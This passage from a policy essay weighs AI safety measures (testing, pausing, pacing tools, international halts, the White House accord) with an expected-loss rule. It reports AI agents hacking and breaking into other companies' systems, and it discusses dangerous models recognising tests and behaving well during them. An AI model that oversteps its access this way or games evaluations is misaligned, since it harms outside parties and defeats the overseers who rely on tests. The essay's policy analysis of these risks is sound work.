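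Rearranging the rule shows how likely a danger has to be before she should act at once. The table gives the thresholds for a loss of 100.

| Cost of the measure | 5% chance that waiting is too late | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 51% | 15% | 10% |
| 20 | 83% | 45% | 33% |

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, should favour even the most expensive measure in every column. Someone who shares Amodei's earlier estimate of 25% should accept a measure that costs 5 when the chance of being too late is 30%, but should reject one that costs 20 even when that chance is 50%. These people could want very different laws even if they agreed about the loss, the costs and the time available, and in practice they disagree about some of those too.

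### What the rule leaves out

Few precautions work completely. If this one would prevent only half the damage, no matter when the minister took it, the most she should pay for it today falls by half, from 3.2 to 1.6.

Waiting may also teach her very little. If the researchers know no more after a year, she faces the same 10% risk with less time left, and she should have been willing to pay up to $10 billion at the start instead of $3.2 billion. The risks of short delays also add up. An official who postpones a decision every year for six years, each time accepting a 5% chance of being too late, runs a 26% chance overall of being too late.

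The measure may itself do harm. A $2 billion licensing scheme is under a limit of $3.2 billion. But if it also has a one in twenty chance of driving the best researchers to a country with no safety rules, and that would do $40 billion of damage, its expected cost is $4 billion, which is over the limit. Amodei's advice to intervene as surgically as possible is partly advice to keep this extra cost small. Harm from an early rule will last longer if people can't easily undo the rule.

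Extinction is the hardest loss to include in this calculation. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. For eight billion people, that is about $100 quadrillion, or more than 800 years of the world's economic output, and it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Even if p and q were each 1%, the rule would justify spending about $10 trillion. If the loss is infinite, the rule justifies spending any amount on any measure against any conceivable route to extinction, which is absurd. It would justify both a ban on AI and a crash programme to build AI that could deflect an asteroid.

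One way round this is to leave extinction out and see whether a smaller catastrophe already justifies the measure. If each death is valued at $13 million, a million deaths are a loss of $13 trillion. A $10 billion inspection system would then be worth starting now if p times q were more than about 1 in 1,300. A 1% chance that the danger is real and an 8% chance that waiting would be too late would be enough. Many people who think extinction very unlikely would accept figures like those. The method doesn't work for the most expensive proposals, so people who want a worldwide halt still have to argue about extinction.

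### Disclosure, reporting and testing

Laws that make companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents prevent little harm directly. They mainly help governments learn more while they wait. If the only precaution that works costs $20 billion, a minister who sees a 10% chance of losing $100 billion should not buy it without learning more, because doing nothing loses her only $10 billion on average. If she is certain to learn after a year whether the loss is coming, and there is a 70% chance that the precaution will still work then, her average loss falls to $4.4 billion, including the cost of the precaution. The information is therefore worth $5.6 billion to her. Real incident reports are much less conclusive and so worth less, but they also cost little.

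In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic and other safety advocates had at first concentrated on measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. In 2023 and 2024 they could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He feared that a detailed law would burden companies and miss the main risks. He had learned from Anthropic's voluntary safety rules that minor requirements could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. A company can fix that problem in its own rules much more easily than a legislature can fix it in a law.

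By June he thought it was time to act, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He wanted governments to regulate frontier models somewhat as they regulate aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only over those four dangers and with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

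Testing is more burdensome than disclosure, but it can prevent harm as well as reveal it. Sacks, who mocks any such agency as a "DMV for AI", thinks the delays would do too much harm. People who are more worried than Amodei can object that authority over releases would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. His later proposal for evaluators inside the companies would partly address this weakness.

Another weakness of his essay is that its proposals include no second, stricter stage ready to begin, though he did want to lay foundations for a faster response. He wrote that AI might come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, "perhaps relatively soon", and that stricter measures might then be necessary, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves" by designing them yet. He also wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI might match a country of geniuses within a year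 or two. If he is right about both, legislators who start work when the greater danger appears will probably finish too late.

### Promises that take effect on evidence

Companies or governments can prepare such a stage by agreeing now on what evidence would start it. *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, proposes that when one AI developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses the relevant work and its rivals pause similar work until adequate precautions are in place. In an earlier survey of 51 experts, 98% agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The word "sufficiently" probably accounts for some of the agreement on pausing, since people with very different thresholds in mind could all say yes.

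The test doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones fail the test. A model that fails then has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170). If a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, a $20 billion pause after a failed test is well worth it, even though more than half of such pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. A model that passes has only a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (20 out of 830), so a pause would cost far more than the $2.4 billion of expected damage.

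If most of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, and it catches only 20 of them, a model that fails has an 18% chance of being dangerous. That is slightly too low to justify the same pause. A pass is also much less reassuring, because 9% of the models that pass are dangerous.

A company that promises to stop at a threshold it set itself can raise that threshold just before reaching it, when stopping has become expensive and its rivals are close behind. A law or a contract with outsiders would make the threshold harder to raise.

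### The pacing letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training. He added that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

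A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 had signed it within about a day. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and three of Anthropic's co-founders among the signatories. The signatories were mainly worried about AI that does AI research, which they thought might advance faster than people could understand or control it.

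The frontier lab employees made a modest request in their open letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated research. These might include ways to check how much computing power a rival is using for training.

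The signatories asked a government because companies have trouble slowing down on their own. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Two companies may each prefer slowing down together to racing. But if only one slows down, the other wins the market, so both race unless they can check on each other. If they can, each can offer to go slowly for as long as the other does. Rivals that agree to hold back their products also risk breaking competition law, which is another reason to involve a government.

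Under this rule, even someone who opposes a pause has a reason to support the letter. If a pause cost $20 billion and the other figures stayed the same, starting one immediately would be far too expensive. If the minister waits, her average loss is $4.4 billion when the chance of being too late is 30%, and $2.4 billion when it is 5%. She should therefore pay up to $2 billion for tools that cut this chance from 30% to 5%. Mowshowitz makes the same argument without numbers. He thinks that in many possible futures people will need to be able to slow development, and that without preparation they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

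OpenAI endorsed the effort too, saying that AI might at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace" it. Someone who thinks that point has already come will find the letter too weak, because it contains no date or threshold and a company can support it while continuing at full speed. People who think slowing AI would lead to deaths or let China take the lead object that a government with the tools to slow AI may use them when it shouldn't. The signatories could weaken both objections by stating what evidence would justify using the tools and who would judge it.

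### A pause and an international halt

Sanders's proposal would suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator. During the pause, no American company could make a more dangerous system, so officials could prepare without falling further behind. He also says what would end the pause, which makes his plan more precise than a general demand to stop. But Congress would have to create an agency, and the agency would have to hire competent staff. Congress has failed to agree on much milder measures, so the pause might last far longer than officials need to prepare.

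The main weakness of an American pause is that other countries would carry on. If half the danger came from foreign developers, the pause would prevent at most half the loss. It might also increase the danger by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Supporters can reply that American companies are currently ahead, so a pause would stop the world's most advanced work for the first few months. That is a reasonable defence of a short pause, but it becomes weaker as other countries catch up.

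People may also learn less during a pause. The Improve the News Foundation summarises the argument that defences against misuse require hands-on experience, so stopping research would make people less safe. But researchers could continue to study existing models if the pause applied only to training stronger ones. Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from. That objection no longer applies, because the models of late 2026 can already attack computer networks and do research.

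An international halt would cover foreign rivals, but it would be the most expensive proposal and the hardest to arrange. The United States and China would both have to agree, and inspectors would need access to data centres and chip factories. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that the president would not cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

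Treaties take a long time. Ireland proposed what became the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1958, and countries signed it ten years later. Even if a treaty on AI took only three years, negotiations that began after conclusive evidence of danger appeared in 2027 would not lead to a halt until 2030. Waiting is therefore much more likely to be too late for a treaty than for a reporting law, which a legislature can pass in months. Someone unsure whether a halt will ever be necessary can consistently want diplomats to start work on one now.

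| Proposal | How it would help | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Governments learn more while they wait | Low | Prevents little harm directly |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block a release | Finds dangerous models and keeps them off the market | Moderate | May miss harm before release |
| Pausing when a model fails a test | Companies respond without a new political argument | Low until a model fails | Relies on good tests and kept promises |
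| Tools for pacing (the July letter) | Makes it less likely that later action comes too late | Low to moderate | No commitment to use them |
| American pause (Sanders) | Stops the leading companies at once | High | Foreign rivals continue |
| International halt | Stops everyone | Very high | Needs rivals to agree and submit to inspection |

A government could adopt the first four together. Incident reports and tests would give it the evidence for a decision to pause, and the pacing tools would make the pause easier to carry out.

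### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration chose a measure weaker than any law on that list. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long apart from the signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently had to disclose such hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from those doing the monitoring, the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company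 corrects any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord imposes no legal duties, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The administration's own guests disagreed about the accord. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it only "a start" and Sacks saying the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. Sacks argued that existing law would punish companies that neglected security, but safety advocates replied that it would do so only after the damage was done.

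Khanna's objection is the most important one. Under the accord, the auditors report their findings to the board. A minister deciding whether to wait needs to see those findings herself, but she will get only what the company chooses to pass on. Outsiders had already complained about secrecy in the administration's other voluntary scheme, government reviews of frontier models. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the confidential framework for those reviews.

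Internal checks have also failed recently. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have listened, but it can do little if executives decide what reaches it. Much will therefore depend on whether the auditors can report to the committee directly.

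People who fear overregulation have less reason to object, since a company can ignore the accord without paying a fine. They might still dislike the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards. If those standards later become law, six of the richest companies in the world will have written the rules for their smaller competitors, which is what Sacks has accused Anthropic of wanting.

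The timing doesn't suggest that the accord caused the lack of a federal law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the deadlock on the morning of the signing. That day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Cruz had said that AI needs guardrails. The accord may since have given senators a reason not to hurry. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told The News International that the government seemed to be showing it was listening while still holding that regulation inhibits innovation.

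The original accord had no deadlines, but the administration and the six companies agreed to some on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

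So far, the accord has satisfied those who did not want a law but few of those who did. The public's view of the accord is less clear. Three-quarters of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm, but the results came out a week before the signing.

The deadlines will provide some evidence about whether voluntary promises work, but a company can meet them just by signing a contract with an auditor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already promised President Biden in July 2023 that outside experts would help test their models before release, and OpenAI's agents still escaped three years later. It would be much stronger evidence if an auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed a valuable model to correct it. Outsiders may not hear of such a case, because the accord does not require anyone to publish the audits.
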